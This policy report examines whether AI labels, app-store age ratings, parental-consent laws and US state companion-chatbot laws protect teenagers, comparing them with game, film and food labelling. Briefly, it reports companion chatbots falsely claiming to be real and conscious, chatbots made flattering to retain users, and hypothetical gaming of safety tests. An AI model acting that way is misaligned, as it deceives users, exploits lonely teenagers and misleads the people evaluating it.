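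A notice can also correct false claims that a chatbot makes about itself. In Common Sense Media's tests, AI companions claimed to be real and conscious. A message from outside the conversation then has a purpose even if the user knew the truth at the start, though it would be better for the chatbot to answer honestly.

### What the adult experiments can tell us about teenagers

The finding that simply labelling a chatbot as AI has no effect probably applies to most older teenagers. It depends on users already knowing that they are talking to an AI, and a 16-year-old who opens ChatGPT for homework knows this as well as an adult does. The finding is less likely to hold for younger children, or for people talking to characters that claim to be human.

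It would be riskier to assume that revealing a chatbot's purpose would halve its influence on teenagers. They might be less practised at recognising persuasion, or they might enjoy spotting it. In the Stanford study, teenagers and young adults rated warnings similarly, which suggests that age makes little difference to how people perceive a warning, but age could still affect what they do next.

Neither AI experiment provides much evidence about long relationships, because participants exchanged at most eight messages with a chatbot that researchers had chosen for them. A teenager who has confided in the same character for a year has far more reason to dismiss a warning or be hurt by it.

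Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that a notice may lose its effect as users get used to it, so one that halves persuasion on the first day could barely reduce it by the thirtieth. A reminder that saddens users might also lose its effect, or it might make a lonely person feel worse over time. The Guatemalan posters were still up after four weeks, but students passed them for only a few minutes a day and had no relationship with soda like the one a person can form with a chatbot.

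Longer experiments with companion chatbots are possible. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to either chat with Replika, a popular companion, or play games every day for three weeks, and checked daily that they did. A summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial of this design with 183 participants. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships compared with playing word games. However, people who saw the chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people.

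That last result makes reminders worth testing, since they are meant to make a chatbot seem less human. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to see the chatbot as more or less human, and people who see it as more human may differ in other ways that also affect their relationships.

### A trial that would settle it

A convincing trial would run for at least three months inside an app that teenagers already use, with consent from them and a parent. The company would randomly assign each teenager to one kind of notice.

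| Notice | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | How use and mood change anyway |
| "You're talking to AI, not a person" | Whether a basic reminder does anything |
| "This AI has no feelings and can't miss you" | Whether denying feelings reduces closeness or causes distress |
| "This app is designed to keep you talking" | Whether revealing the purpose works outside politics |
| A suggested break, with a friend to message or something else to do | Whether an alternative helps, as it may have done in the Guatemalan schools |

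The fourth notice would have to describe the app accurately. Where the law already requires reminders for minors, every group in the trial would need to see the required reminder, and the trial could test different additions to that reminder.

The main outcome should be time spent, taken from the app's logs and from the phone, whose data would also show any switch to another companion. Researchers would also need to measure how much teenagers confide in the chatbot, how close they feel to it, how lonely they are, and their mood in the hour after a notice. They should decide in advance to report results separately for heavy users and for those who were lonely at the start. If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, the lonely group would confide more or feel worse after a reminder, even if the average teenager didn't react.

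The same trial could test timing by randomly showing each notice either when it is due or in the next conversation. Comparing what happened next across thousands of cases would show whether a reminder's effect depends on the conversation, as Laestadius and Campos-Castillo suspect. In a conversation about suicide, the app should send crisis help instead of randomising the notice, and independent monitors would need the power to stop the trial.

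To detect a *d* of 0.1, the trial would need about 1,570 teenagers in each group, or nearly 8,000 in total. Detecting an effect as small as TikTok's might require 25,000 per group, which only a large company could manage.

Even such a trial might not show whether notices affect suicide risk. If one teenager in 1,000 had a serious crisis during the trial, researchers would need about 23,500 in each group to have a good chance of detecting that a notice had doubled the rate. For harms that rare, they would also have to examine individual cases, including what the chatbot said and which notices the teenager saw beforehand.

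## Do ratings change what companies make and what stores allow?

American shops got much better at refusing to sell restricted games, films and music to minors during the twelve years when federal officials sent teenagers to test them. Companies also change products to get better labels, although the best measurements of this come from food. AI companies have added protections for teenagers since 2024, but bad ratings, lawsuits and new laws came so close together that nobody knows how much the ratings contributed.

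### Teenagers at the till

In 2000, a contractor for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, recruited 13- to 16-year-olds from 46 states and the District of Columbia. Each tried, without a parent, to buy a ticket to an R-rated film, a CD with the explicit-lyrics sticker and a game rated M. The FTC's *Mystery Shopper Survey and Parent-Child Survey* (2000) covers 1,158 attempts. The FTC last ran such a survey in spring 2012.

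| Product | Sellers refused, 2000 | Sellers refused, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket to an R-rated film | 54% | 76% |
| CD with an explicit-lyrics sticker | 15% | 53% |
| Game rated M | 16% | 87% |

The first survey, in 2000, included nearly 400 attempts to buy each product, so chance can't explain the change for games. Only 15% of clerks in that survey asked the young game buyers their age, and even 13-year-olds were able to buy a game at 76% of game shops. The FTC had added DVDs to the survey by 2003, and in 2012 shops refused to sell R-rated DVDs in 70% of attempts.

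An M rating already meant 17 and up in 2000, so the improvement came from the stores. The ESRB credits its twice-yearly undercover audits and a council of retailers that works with it on store policies, though it has an interest in that explanation. The FTC was also urging the industry to restrict sales and publishing results for named chains, and retailers had reason to fear legislation. The surveys can't separate the effects of these pressures because every large chain faced them at the same time.

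Differences within single chains suggest that store procedures matter more than the rating. The M rating for games and the R rating for films set the same age limit, but in 2012 Target refused all 37 teenagers who tried to buy M-rated games and sold R-rated DVDs to 51% of those who tried. Barnes & Noble sold R-rated DVDs to 48% of the teenagers who tried to buy them, and unrated versions of R-rated films to 14%.

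A store's refusal to sell a game to a child doesn't necessarily keep the child from getting it. In the FTC's 2000 survey of families, 15% of parents and 25% of children said the child usually bought games alone. An adult therefore took part in most purchases, which a clerk's refusal would not have affected. Teenagers could also ask an older friend to buy for them, or buy a ticket to a PG film and walk into a different one. The FTC measured sales to minors but did not measure what minors watched or played.

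A law doesn't guarantee enforcement either. Gosselt and colleagues note that Dutch law bans selling films or games to children who are too young for them. Yet *Media Rating Systems* (2012), their separate study of Dutch shops, found poor compliance with the age limits. The American shops improved without a federal law against such sales. The two countries' results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a voluntary rule with regular checks can work better than a law that few shops expect anyone to enforce.

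### Why a sales rule is different from advice

An M rating that is only advice depends on a 15-year-old deciding against a game he wants, or on a parent deciding for him. As a sales rule, the rating depends instead on a cashier, who only has to ask for identification, doesn't want the game, and may lose the job for ignoring the rule.

A sales rule also makes the rating cost the publisher more. A game might have 100,000 likely buyers, including 20,000 under 17 who would buy it themselves. If the rating is only advice and puts off one in ten of these younger buyers, the publisher loses 2,000 sales. If shops refuse to sell to 87% of them, as in 2012, it could lose up to 17,400 sales, though fewer if some get an adult to buy the game. Only the larger loss is likely to justify removing a scene or a feature.

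Store enforcement can therefore affect what companies make as well as what people buy. If a restrictive rating attracts teenagers, enforcement takes away most of what the company could gain from that.

### What film and game companies change

Companies have edited films to change their ratings. *The King's Speech* received an R in the United States because its stammering king swears during speech therapy. In 2011, its American distributor released a PG-13 version with some of the swearing muted. The edit met an American rule that British raters did not share. In Britain, children of 12 could already see the original at the cinema without an adult.

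Such edits can be temporary. Studios sold unrated DVDs of films rated R in cinemas, and these could restore material they had cut to avoid a harsher rating. In 2010, 47% of the FTC's teenage shoppers managed to buy an unrated version, compared with 38% for R-rated DVDs. By 2012 the figure was 30% for both. A rating that changes the cinema version may therefore have little effect on what a teenager sees at home.

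It is harder to tell whether game publishers have removed features because of the new German and European criteria. In Germany, features such as loot boxes raised the rating of about one game in ten in 2024. The publishers of those games had kept the features, at least until they submitted the games for rating. A game whose publisher removed loot boxes beforehand to keep its rating low would not be included in that count.

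At least one large publisher accepted the higher rating. Germany's board had rated Electronic Arts' FIFA football games suitable for all ages, but it gave the 2023 successor, *EA Sports FC 24*, a 12, and the game still sold random packs of players. The 12 rating probably reduced sales only slightly, since parents buy many games for younger children and a football game has an established audience. Europe's new minimum of 16 for paid random items is a stronger test, but it has applied only to games submitted since June 2026.

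Reed Smith advises publishers to work out which rating each feature would trigger and what a higher rating would cost them. If they do, some will conclude that keeping the feature would earn them more than getting the lower rating.

Other rules push publishers in the same direction as ratings. A game whose players can't block or report one another gets an 18 from PEGI, but the board's director said console makers and other platforms would probably reject such a game anyway. It would probably also break Britain's Online Safety Act, which carries fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million. A publisher that adds a block button in 2026 may be more worried about the fine than the rating. The effect of ratings would be easier to isolate for daily login rewards, which raise a game's rating but attract fewer legal threats.

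### Trans fats

Food labelling provides better evidence of how much producers can change their products. Since 2006, American food packages have had to state how many grams of trans fat, which increases the risk of heart disease, are in a serving. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan et al., 2019) combined 60 studies of nutrition labels from several countries.

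| Outcome | Change with labelling |
|---|---|
| Calories consumers took in | −6.6% |
| Total fat consumers took in | −10.6% |
| Sodium in products | −8.9% |
| Trans fat in products | −64.3% |

If a biscuit contains 2 grams of trans fat, a 64.3% cut leaves 0.7 grams. Everyone who eats the biscuit benefits, including children who can't read the label. Without that cut, consumers would have to give up nearly two of every three biscuits to reduce their intake by as much.

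The trans fat estimate is the most favourable result, but it comes from only three studies and has a plausible range of about 38% to 91%. Producers reduced sodium by about as much as consumers reduced their intake of calories and fat, and there was no clear change in the calories or saturated fat in products. Lawsuits, campaigns and local bans were also pushing American companies to remove trans fats, so the label probably didn't cause all of that reduction.

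Trans fat was unusually easy to remove because laboratories can measure it in grams, manufacturers had other oils available, and hardly anyone chose a food because it contained trans fat. Similarly, few users would mind if a company fixed a chatbot's failure to offer a crisis hotline. But people prefer replies that take their side, so a company that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose users to a competitor. A bad rating is therefore more likely to improve crisis referrals than to make a companion chatbot less agreeable.

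### Designing for the label

Companies can also improve the label more than the product. American food companies may list trans fat as "0 g" when a serving contains less than half a gram. Cutting the amount from 2 grams per serving to 0.4 is a real improvement, but someone who eats three servings still gets 1.2 grams from a food labelled as having none.

A chatbot maker could do something similar by adding a hotline number to every reply to a sad message. The chatbot would score well on a test that counts only missed referrals, but teenagers who were just upset about an exam would learn to ignore the number. To discourage this, testers have to count unnecessary referrals as well as missed ones, which the Youth AI Safety Institute's prompts allow them to do.

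Ratings can also encourage companies to make content stronger. A film with a mild rating may look childish to teenagers, so a studio that wants to attract them has a reason to add some swearing and get a PG-13. That rating also lets the studio include more gunfire, as long as it stays below the threshold for an R. Studios rarely announce that they add material for this reason, so it is hard to establish how often they do.

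Apple's minimum rating of 18+ for romantic companions could lead companies to make their characters more explicit, since a company that has given up on a lower rating has little to lose by doing so. If the store keeps minors out, this would mainly affect adults. But in countries where a store displays the rating and still lets teenagers download the app, they could end up with a more explicit product than before.

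### What AI companies changed, and when

Character.AI made its largest change for minors after a year of lawsuits. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended conversations between its AI characters and users under 18 by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). In the meantime, it limited these conversations to two hours a day and then lowered the limit. It also announced a new age-assurance system. The Australian regulator eSafety confirms that the ban took effect on schedule.

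The table sets the changes at Character.AI and OpenAI beside the events that came before them.

| Date | Pressure on the company | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide, sued Character.AI | Announced changes the same day to block sexual conversations with minors |
| Spring 2025 | Common Sense Media advised that nobody under 18 should use companion apps | Character.AI kept open-ended chat available to minors for about six more months |
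| August 2025 | The parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI | Introduced parental controls the following month |
| October 2025 | Character.AI faced more family lawsuits, questions from regulators and critical news reports | Announced the end of open-ended chat for minors |
| October 2025 | Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT a "high" risk | Began using age prediction in January 2026 and launched ChatGPT for Teens in August |
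| October 2026 | The Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable" risk | Disputed the testing, but added a missing fact about parental alerts to its help page |

The Setzer family's lawsuit may have affected when Character.AI announced its 2024 changes more than whether it made them. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the changes came on the day the family sued, which on its own suggests that the lawsuit prompted them. But engineers can't build new protections in a day, so at least some of the work must have started earlier.

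Character.AI gave different reasons for its age limit in 2025. Its announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators but did not mention the lawsuits, according to Futurism's *Scratch That*. A company defending itself in court has good reason not to present a product change as a response to the case. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* reports that the decision followed a growing number of suits by families. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families, said it was the only time in 30 years he had seen a company take responsibility this way.

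The ratings may still have influenced Character.AI's decision. Common Sense Media's advice to keep minors off companion apps was close to what the company eventually did, and journalists and regulators may have relied on the group's tests when they questioned the company. If so, Character.AI could truthfully say it was responding to regulators even though a rating had helped start the process. Fung and colleagues expect disclosure to work this way, through intermediaries.

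It is also hard to tell what led OpenAI to make its teen version. In its August 2026 announcement, OpenAI said the product built on its parental controls, its rules for how models should treat under-18s, and its age-prediction system. OpenAI also introduced alerts to parents about eating disorders and began publishing the results of its own tests with teen-specific standards. The announcement does not give a rating or a lawsuit as a reason for any of these changes. Some features also match legal requirements, such as California's requirement that companion chatbots remind minors to take breaks.

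The teen version launched before the "unacceptable" rating, so that rating can't have caused it, although the earlier "high" rating might have contributed. OpenAI's reply, as Fried reports it, disputed the findings and announced no changes to the product. The clearest change that followed the testing was the help-page note about the three-hour delay before parental alerts work, which informed parents better but didn't change the alerts.

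The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether Common Sense Media's ratings caused a major product change at either company. It covers only two companies, and both were under several pressures at once.

A better test would use the many small companion apps, which face fewer lawsuits and less press attention. A tester could examine 200 of them and send every developer its results. It would then publish the ratings of a random half immediately and the rest after three months. If developers in the first group fixed more faults during those months, publicity would be the likely reason. If both groups improved equally, private test results might be enough to prompt fixes. The tester would have to disclose any immediate danger at once and leave that app out of the comparison.

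### Laws that require a parent's approval

In 2025, Texas, Utah and Louisiana passed laws that turn an app's age rating into part of a sales rule, and Alabama followed in 2026. Hales (2026), in *App Store Accountability Act Comparison Chart*, compares the first three. Under the Texas law, a download works like this:

1. The app store checks whether a person opening a new account is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or an adult.
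2. If the person is a minor, the store links the account to a parent's, after checking that the adult has legal authority over the child.
3. When the child tries to download an app, the store shows the parent its age rating, the content that led to the rating, and how the app uses personal data.
4. The parent approves or refuses that app. The store may not ask for one approval that covers several downloads.
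5. If the app changes significantly, the store has to ask again.

Consent screens remove two of the obstacles that kept parents from using older ratings. Parents learn that their child wants a chatbot before the child installs it, and they see the rating without having to look for it. Refusing also takes no more effort than approving, whereas setting a V-chip required going through five menus.

The mother of a 14-year-old may still get little help from the approval screen. For ChatGPT, it would show her a 13+ rating, which looks like a recommendation to approve. The law does not require the store to show her the institute's "unacceptable" rating. She may also stop reading the screens if she has already approved 30 games.

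The laws rely on ratings that developers assign. Under the Texas law, a developer is not liable for an incorrect rating if it applies widely adopted industry standards consistently and in good faith, according to the Fifth Circuit's order in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). Utah and Louisiana instead require ratings to reflect an app's suitability for minors, and the law firm Wiley's *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026) warns that developers there could be liable for inaccurate or misleading ratings. That liability would give a companion-app maker a stronger reason to avoid an undeserved 4+ rating, but only if someone sues or prosecutes.

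The requirement to ask parents again after significant changes could suit chatbots, which change much more than films do. In Texas, it covers changes to an app's rating and any material change to how the app works. The Fifth Circuit understood a material change to be one that could influence whether a parent allows continued use. A new romantic mode would surely qualify. A model update that makes the chatbot more flattering might influence a parent just as much, but the developer could easily treat it as routine.

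### Where the laws stand

| State | Status |
|---|---|
| Texas | In force since 28 May 2026, while a constitutional challenge continues |
| Alabama | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Utah | Main duties begin on 6 May 2027; only private lawsuits can enforce them |
| Louisiana | Takes effect on 1 July 2027 |

The Texas law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but a federal judge blocked it in December, ruling that it probably violated the First Amendment. An appeals court lifted the block in May, and the Supreme Court declined to restore it on 6 July (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). The appeals court had heard the case by early August (Sellers, 2026, *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks*), and no ruling has been reported since. In Utah, a technology trade group dropped its challenge in April after legislators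 changed the law (McDermott, *Effort to invalidate original Utah App Store Act voluntarily dismissed*), though companies could bring new challenges.

Even where the law is in force, it misses many teenagers. In Texas, Apple checks new accounts but exempts existing ones, according to Tech Times' *Texas App Store Age Verification Active* (2026). A 15-year-old who opened an account in 2024 can therefore keep using it without a check. In Alabama, stores must also check older accounts and get parents' consent for those that belong to minors by 1 October 2027, according to JD Supra's *Alabama Becomes the Fourth State to Enact An App Store Accountability Act*.

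Browsers leave a larger gap because the laws cover software downloaded from an app store, not websites. If a father refuses his daughter's request for the ChatGPT app, she can still open ChatGPT's website on the same phone. If she doesn't sign in, she also avoids any parental controls linked to her account. She can reach companion services that run on websites the same way.

Some phones also come with an AI assistant already installed, so a child doesn't have to ask a parent to approve a download. Louisiana's amended law will require a parent's consent before a minor first opens a preloaded app, with exceptions for core functions of the operating system. It is uncertain whether a built-in assistant counts as a core function. A browser would probably need consent, but a parent who consents allows access to the whole web without seeing a rating for any chatbot on it.

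Because Texas exempts existing accounts from the checks, researchers could follow teenagers who opened accounts shortly before and shortly after the checks began, and compare how much each group uses chatbots. The two groups should be fairly similar, although some families may have hurried to open an account before the deadline. Researchers would need to record browser use as well as app use, because a teenager who switched to the website would otherwise appear to have stopped.

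## Can disclosure take the place of safety rules?

Disclosure is a poor replacement for safety rules on chatbots, because a label protects a child only if several people act on it. All twelve US states with laws on companion chatbots require companies to do more than inform users. Labels aren't always easier to defend in court either, since American judges have blocked compulsory warnings while allowing some age checks.

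### Why compulsory disclosure often fails

The best-known critics of compulsory disclosure are two law professors. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, searched the statutes of California, Illinois and Michigan and found several hundred laws that force somebody to disclose something. They then reviewed research on whether such laws help people decide, and concluded that most don't. Their explanation is that success takes an "impossibly long series of unlikely achievements":

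1. Lawmakers have to choose a problem that information can solve and specify the right information.
2. Companies have to interpret the rule, collect the facts and present them clearly, even when they would rather not.
3. Readers have to notice the information, understand it and use it to make a better choice.
4. Each of these steps often fails, and one failure is enough to defeat the law.
5. Therefore most disclosure laws achieve little, and they can also displace rules that would have worked better.

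Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that information sometimes helps people, but they object to the standard statement that a legislature writes in advance for everyone, such as "companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors". A 14-year-old who reads that sentence can't tell whether it applies to them.

Disclosure can lead companies to change their products. Food companies cut trans fat sharply once they had to list it on the packet, although other pressures contributed. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) therefore goes too far in claiming that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

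In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) advise policymakers to decide which problems need real regulation and then work out what kind would help. They don't offer one general alternative to mandated disclosure.

### Restaurants and hospitals

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, studied eight American disclosure systems and were more hopeful. They found that disclosure works when people get information they can easily use, when and where they already make a decision. Companies must then notice that customers are responding, and improve.

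The best example for supporters of disclosure is Los Angeles County, where restaurants have had to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window since 1997. Early research found that restaurants with high grades earned more, those with a C earned less, and hygiene improved. It also reported fewer hospital admissions for food-related illness. In 2019, the legal scholar Daniel Ho and two colleagues disputed the result on hospital admissions, attributing the apparent drop to a salmonella outbreak that had hit southern California at the start of the period. The grades may therefore have changed where people ate without making them much healthier.

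Disclosure of medical errors worked badly. Some American hospitals were ten times safer than others, yet few patients used published error reports to choose between them. Patients relied instead on their doctors and families, and many had little choice of hospital. Errors were also hard to define, and they were easy to miss because few people were present when they happened.

The table compares the restaurant grades with three kinds of AI label.

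| Condition | Restaurant grade | App store's 13+ | Institute's risk rating | In-chat notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | One letter | One number | One word, backed by a long report | One sentence |
| Timely | In the window as customers arrive | On the store page, but not in a browser | On a website parents have to find | During the conversation |
| Comparable | Same checklist for every restaurant | Same scale, but developers supply the answers | Only between products that took the same test | No, because every chatbot shows much the same notice |
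| Tied to a decision | Where to eat | Whether to download | Whether to allow the app, if a parent looks | Whether to keep talking |

App store ratings are the most similar to restaurant grades. Their main weakness is accuracy, because no inspector checks the apps. In-chat notices are simple and well timed, but they can't help anyone choose between two chatbots, so they give companies no reason to compete on safety.

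Chatbots resemble hospitals more than restaurants in other ways. Serious failures are rare, happen in private and can be hard to tell from bad luck. Families often choose a chatbot because a friend or a school uses it.

Weil and colleagues say governments should look for tools other than disclosure when nobody agrees on how to measure a risk, when the risk is hard to explain, or when no agency can supervise the system. The first condition clearly applies to chatbots, whose testers still change their standards from year to year. Weil and colleagues also prefer bans when people would respond to disclosure so differently that some would still face an unacceptable hazard, such as mercury in food.

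Partial measurements can distort behaviour. Hospitals that had to publish some safety results had a reason to turn away very sick patients. Similarly, a chatbot company could improve its score by ending every conversation that mentions sadness, which would leave a lonely 15-year-old with less help.

### A chain of four steps

Suppose that 1,000 children want to use apps that are unsuitable for them, and that a rating is the only barrier. The percentages below are hypothetical and illustrate how the losses build up.

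| Step | Share that succeeds | Children remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The rating is right | 80% | 800 |
| A parent checks it | 50% | 400 |
| That parent acts on it | 60% | 240 |
| The restriction holds | 70% | 168 |

Every step succeeds at least half the time, but the rating restricts only about 17% of the children:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.168

Improving one step at a time helps less than one might hope.

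| Change | Children restricted |
|---|---|
| Every rating is right | 21% |
| Every restriction holds | 24% |
| Every parent who checks also acts | 28% |
| Every parent checks | 34% |
| All four steps succeed 90% of the time | 66% |
| All four steps succeed 50% of the time | 6% |

With these numbers, a perfectly accurate rating system would protect only about 4 more children in every 100. Getting parents to look would help four times as much, which is one argument for consent screens that show them the rating. Each step would have to succeed about 84% of the time for even half of the children to be restricted.

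The share of children whom a rating restricts is probably lower among those most at risk. Ratings are least reliable for long, emotional conversations. A teenager who confides in a chatbot may hide it from a parent, and a teenager who depends on one has the strongest reason to get around a block. If the four shares for these children were 60%, 30%, 50% and 40%, the rating would restrict fewer than 4% of them.

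If 100 of the 1,000 children belonged to the high-risk group, the rating would restrict about 4 of them and 164 of the other 900. The overall result would still be 17%, so a survey that reported only the total would not show how few high-risk children were restricted. Some parents of struggling children do watch them closely, though, which would raise the figures for checking and acting.

The calculation covers only what parents do, so it leaves out any benefit from companies redesigning their products.

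### Protections that are on by default

A protection that the company switches on has fewer steps than a label. The company has to recognise that the user is a minor, and the protection has to work. If a company recognised 80% of minors and its protection worked 75% of the time, it would protect 60% of minors, more than three times the label's 17%. The 75% figure is close to the share of crisis prompts (74%) for which ChatGPT offered some resource in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests.

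A bad default protection can still help fewer minors than a label. If the company recognised 40% of minors and the protection worked 40% of the time, only 16% would benefit. But a default doesn't depend on an attentive parent, so it may help children most when their parents never look at ratings.

A company can apply some protections without knowing a user's age. It can refer anyone who mentions suicide to a crisis line, and an adult who didn't need the number loses a few seconds. Blocking romantic role-play for everyone would take more away from adults, so a company that wants to offer it only to adults has to find out which users are minors.

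### What the state laws require

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. By September, twelve states had laws specifically about companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

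All twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares how often eleven of them require reminders. Its comparison dates from June, before Hawaii's bill became law.

| Reminder | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours, for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours, for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
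| Every hour for minors, every three hours for adults | Connecticut, Washington |

A 14-year-old who talks to an AI companion for two hours and fifty minutes would get two reminders in Washington and none in Oregon, apart from any notice at the start.

Washington and Oregon are neighbours, and their laws both take effect in 2027, so researchers could compare teenagers' use in the two states before and after. The laws differ in other ways, so a small difference in use would be hard to interpret, but a large effect of hourly reminders should be detectable.

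The laws also require companies to change what their chatbots do:

- All twelve require a protocol that detects talk of suicide or self-harm and refers the user to help. Oregon's also requires further intervention, based on clinical best practice, if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources.
- Ten have extra duties for minors, which generally include blocking sexually explicit content, limiting manipulation and emotional dependence, and giving parents controls. New York and Rhode Island are the exceptions.
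- Washington's forbids chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user. Several other states forbid this only with minors.
- Colorado's and Georgia's require companies to make commercially reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages, although Georgia limits this to cases where the risk of sexual material justifies it.

Connecticut's law is the strictest. It bars a company from offering a companion chatbot to minors if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Tobey and colleagues note that most other states require only reasonable measures to prevent such output. Since almost any chatbot can produce something harmful in a long enough conversation, a strict reading of Connecticut's law could amount to a ban on companion chatbots for minors.

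How much the other laws achieve will depend on what counts as "reasonable". In August, Colorado's attorney general proposed rules that would make this depend partly on how effective a company's safeguards are and whether the company tests, monitors and fixes them. The public could comment until 26 October. Under rules like these, a published test showing that a chatbot missed a quarter of crisis referrals could become evidence against its maker. Risk ratings would then be useful even if parents didn't read them.

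Most of these laws combine disclosure with stronger rules, which is evidence against the fear that disclosure displaces them. California offers some support for that fear. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law based largely on notices and crisis protocols, and vetoed a bill that would have kept many AI companions away from minors. The milder law may have made the veto easier, but the stricter bill might have failed anyway.

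### California's SB 243

The milder law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. The table is based on the summaries in Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026).

| Duty | Users it covers | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Say that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could think it was human | Everyone | Disclosure |
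| Say that companions may not suit some minors | Everyone | Warning |
| Say that the chatbot is AI, and repeat this with a suggestion to take a break at least every three hours | Known minors | Disclosure |
| Maintain and publish a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content and refer users to crisis services | Everyone | Safety duty |
| Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling minors to engage in sexual conduct | Known minors | Safety duty |
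| Report crisis referrals and protocols to the state each year, from July 2027 | Companies, not users | Disclosure |

The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and some voice assistants. According to the committee's analysis, general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companions, so the law may cover the products that account for much of teenagers' emotional use of AI.

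The duties to minors apply only when the company knows the user is a minor. A company that never estimates ages therefore has fewer duties than one that does. Age-estimation rules in Colorado and Georgia partly close that gap.

The annual reports will be hard to interpret. A company that reports 50,000 crisis referrals might have more distressed users than one that reports 5,000, or it might be better at noticing them. To tell which, the state would also need to know how many conversations should have led to a referral. It could estimate that number by having clinicians review a random sample of conversations under privacy protection.

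Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal costs. The minimum matters because few people could put a dollar value on the harm from a missed reminder.

AB 1988, a bill the committee considered in April 2026, proposed both a warning and a pause in the conversation. After a user's first statement that credibly suggested an intention to harm themselves or others, the chatbot would have to display a warning and crisis contacts. After a second such statement within 72 hours, it would have to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. The pause would take effect even if a teenager ignored the warning, but it could also leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to while they waited. The bill's value would therefore depend heavily on how quickly moderators responded and whether the user called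 the crisis line.

### The European rule

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required a simpler notice since 2 August 2026. Companies must design chatbots to tell people clearly, no later than the first interaction, that they are interacting with AI. The duty doesn't apply if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

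The article doesn't require any reminder after the first notice, or any statement that a companion has no feelings.

Article 5 of the Act goes beyond disclosure. It bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age in ways that distort their behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A companion designed to make lonely children dependent might break that rule whatever notices it displayed, but regulators would have to prove both the distortion and the likely harm.

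### Warnings on social media

Four states have passed laws requiring warnings on social media, following Murthy's proposal. *State Mandated Social Media Warning Labels Open New Front* (Ratnam, 2026) reports that California's is among the most detailed. Each day a minor logs in, a black warning box must cover at least a quarter of the screen for ten seconds unless the user closes it. After three hours of use, a box that the user can't close must cover three quarters of the screen for 30 seconds, and it must reappear every hour after that.

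NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, has challenged all four laws.

| State | Warning | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| California | Daily box for minors, larger after three hours | Due to take effect in January 2027; NetChoice has sued |
| Colorado | Notices to minors about the effects of social media | Blocked by a federal judge in November 2025 |
| Minnesota | Mental health warning each time someone opens a platform | On hold since July 2026 while the case continues |
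| New York | Mental health warning about addictive features | Signed in December 2025; NetChoice sued on 13 November 2026 |

Hoggard's *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked* (2026) reported the hold on Minnesota's law on the day it was due to start. Foster's *NetChoice Sues New York* (2026) announced the trade group's newest case.

Supporters compare these warnings to those on cigarettes, but Ratnam describes a 2021 trial in which graphic labels gave smokers a worse opinion of cigarettes without reducing how much they smoked. Rachel Rodgers, a psychologist at Northeastern University, told Ratnam that teenagers probably already know about the risks of heavy social media use. She added that restrictions on where people can smoke make tobacco warnings more effective. California's 30-second box is partly a restriction too, since it interrupts use whether or not anyone reads it.

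### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies say things as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts usually judge other required messages more strictly.

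Courts have struck down two state laws that required labels on video games. Illinois required a large "18" sticker on sexually explicit games, and a federal appeals court rejected the law in 2006. The judges held that whether a game is sexually explicit is a matter of opinion, unlike the ingredients in a food. California banned sales of violent games to minors and required an "18" on the box. Another appeals court rejected both parts in 2009. It reasoned that without the sales ban, the "18" would falsely indicate that minors couldn't legally buy the game. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court agreed that the sales ban was unconstitutional. These rulings didn't affect ESRB's ratings, because the industry uses them voluntarily.

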